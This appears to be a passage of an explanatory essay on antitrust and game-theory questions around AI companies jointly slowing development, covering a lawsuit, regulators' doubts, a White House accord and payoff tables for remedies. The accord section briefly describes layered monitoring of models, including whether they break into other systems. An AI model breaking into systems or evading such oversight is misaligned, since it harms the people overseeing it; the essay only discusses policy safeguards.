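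Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't mind if each company chooses on its own to slow down, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to rivals settling the matter among themselves, an objection much like the Supreme Court's in the engineers' case. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not only that four executives praised the same idea in public.

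### Where the competition authorities stand

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Companies seem to have asked Washington for more than Amodei's waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, so that the companies could slow down together. "Moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out.

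Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was also unsympathetic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The two requests can be consistent, since a company that expects Congress to take years may want permission to act sooner. But companies would need an exemption much less if a law set the limit, so it is reasonable to ask which request they would give up.

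American law leaves more room for technical standards. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standards work get a "rule of reason" review, meaning that their effects on competition are weighed before any are condemned. He thinks this supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on price or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Because of the engineers' case, companies would still have trouble defending a slowdown by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

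The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more explicit about standards that serve goals such as reducing pollution. Such a standard is unlikely to raise concerns if, among other conditions, any competitor can help set it, nobody has to adopt it, and participants remain free to exceed it. A shared method for testing AI models could meet these conditions, but a binding limit on the speed of AI development could not, because it works only if companies have to obey it.

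### What the White House Accord requires

President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation. On September 29, 2026, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives who signed for the companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

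The accord commits each company that trains and deploys the most advanced models to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor checks again. A committee of independent board members oversees all of it and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

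These measures are all voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord has no penalties and, as Gan notes, nothing in it concerns speed. Making the four layers compulsory would still leave speed unaddressed.

The accord sets no speed limit, which makes it easier to defend as something other than a cartel but leaves out the part of Amodei's plan that most required cooperation. A company can hire an auditor on its own at a modest cost, but it may lose its place in the market if it slows down while its rivals don't. The regular meetings still carry some legal risk, because rivals who meet to discuss safety can also discuss release dates.

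The audits don't have to be public either. If customers never see the results, safety remains a hidden quality, and they can't reward the company with the best results. The accord could still prevent accidents, because a board that learns of a fault has a reason to fix it.

### Whom would a slowdown protect?

According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the critics Doctorow and Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article about Amodei's earlier proposals, similarly argues that Anthropic can afford the staff to deal with complicated rules, while a ten-person start-up can't.

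Suppose audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but twice the revenue of one with sales of $10 million. A speed limit on improving models could protect the leaders even more, because a newcomer with a better method couldn't use it to overtake them. The leaders would also save the money they would have spent defending their position, and they could charge more because they had less to fear from rivals. On this view, Amodei's plan resembles the carmakers' agreement but has a more persuasive justification.

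The critics' other concern is lost progress. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that small differences in growth matter enormously over time. He calculated that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lists Cowen among the writers who have argued that when one company slows down, a rival presses ahead. The public would then lose some of the benefits and be no safer.

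Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so he can't treat delay as free. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Counting only those lives, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points

That threshold is low for anyone who puts the total risk at 5% or more. But if rivals outside the agreement pressed ahead and undid nine-tenths of the benefit, a delay would need to cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points before their response to leave a reduction of 0.125 points. The calculation also leaves out wealth, future generations and the chance that the extra year is wasted.

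Supporters can answer the charge of protecting incumbents by pointing out that R and O are separate quantities. A rule may be profitable for large companies and still save lives, so a benefit to Anthropic doesn't mean that the public would lose. The rule could also apply only above a certain amount of computing power, which would spare the ten-person start-up but still bind a newcomer large enough to threaten the leaders.

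Taxing away any extra profit that a slowdown brought the companies would test their motives. Sellers who fixed a price would lose interest in their agreement, while companies that feared a catastrophe would still want theirs. The extra profit would be hard to measure, but a company's reaction to the proposal might still indicate its motives.

The critics' objection is strongest against a private agreement, or an exemption broad enough to allow one, because the companies would choose the limit themselves. It is weaker against a limit that a public body sets and can lift. In an earlier essay, Amodei favored binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. But that agency is also a warning, because it had delegated much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

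### What four remedies change in the game

In the earlier two-company AI game, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. If the risk of disaster is 5%, a company that builds while the other pauses gains 5 compared with a joint pause. Each of the usual remedies is meant to remove that gain in a different way.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it takes to keep both companies paused |
|---|---|---|
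| Private pledge | What each company expects the other to do | Nothing is enough unless breaking the pledge costs the company more than 5 |
| Publicly enforced rule | The payoff from building | An expected penalty above 5 |
| Liability | The builder's loss in a disaster | An additional payment above 100 |
| Prize-sharing | The gap between winning and losing | A transfer above about 5.3 from winner to loser |

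At a 20% risk, where the game is a stag hunt, a believable pledge is enough by itself. At a 5% risk, it fails for the same reason the grant writers' promise did. Customers or employees might punish a company that broke its word, but only if they found out.

A large enough public penalty works even for companies that don't trust each other. An expected penalty just above 5 keeps a company from being the first to build, but stopping a company that thinks its rival is already building takes more than 9.5. The expected penalty is the fine times the chance of being caught, so with a 50% chance of detection, the fines would have to exceed 10 and 19 respectively. Inspectors can therefore be as useful as bigger fines. How outsiders fare depends on who writes the rule and how well they resist lobbying.

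Liability leaves the decision with the company, which is an advantage when the company knows its product better than any regulator. The payment has to be as high as 100 because it falls due only one time in twenty, and the company may be unable to pay that much. Compulsory insurance would help, because the company would pay a fair premium of 5 in advance for 100 of cover, but no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

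If the winner shares the prize by transferring 5.3 to the loser, the winner ends up with 4.7 and the loser with −4.7, and neither company wants to be the first to break a pause. If they shared everything equally, neither would gain by building even if the other did. But sharing the prize would also weaken their incentive to make better products, and antitrust law normally forbids rivals from pooling their profits. A tax on very large AI profits would shrink the prize without any deal between the companies, and the public would get the money. However, the tax wouldn't reduce the loser's loss, so a company that feared its rival was about to build would still have a reason to rush.
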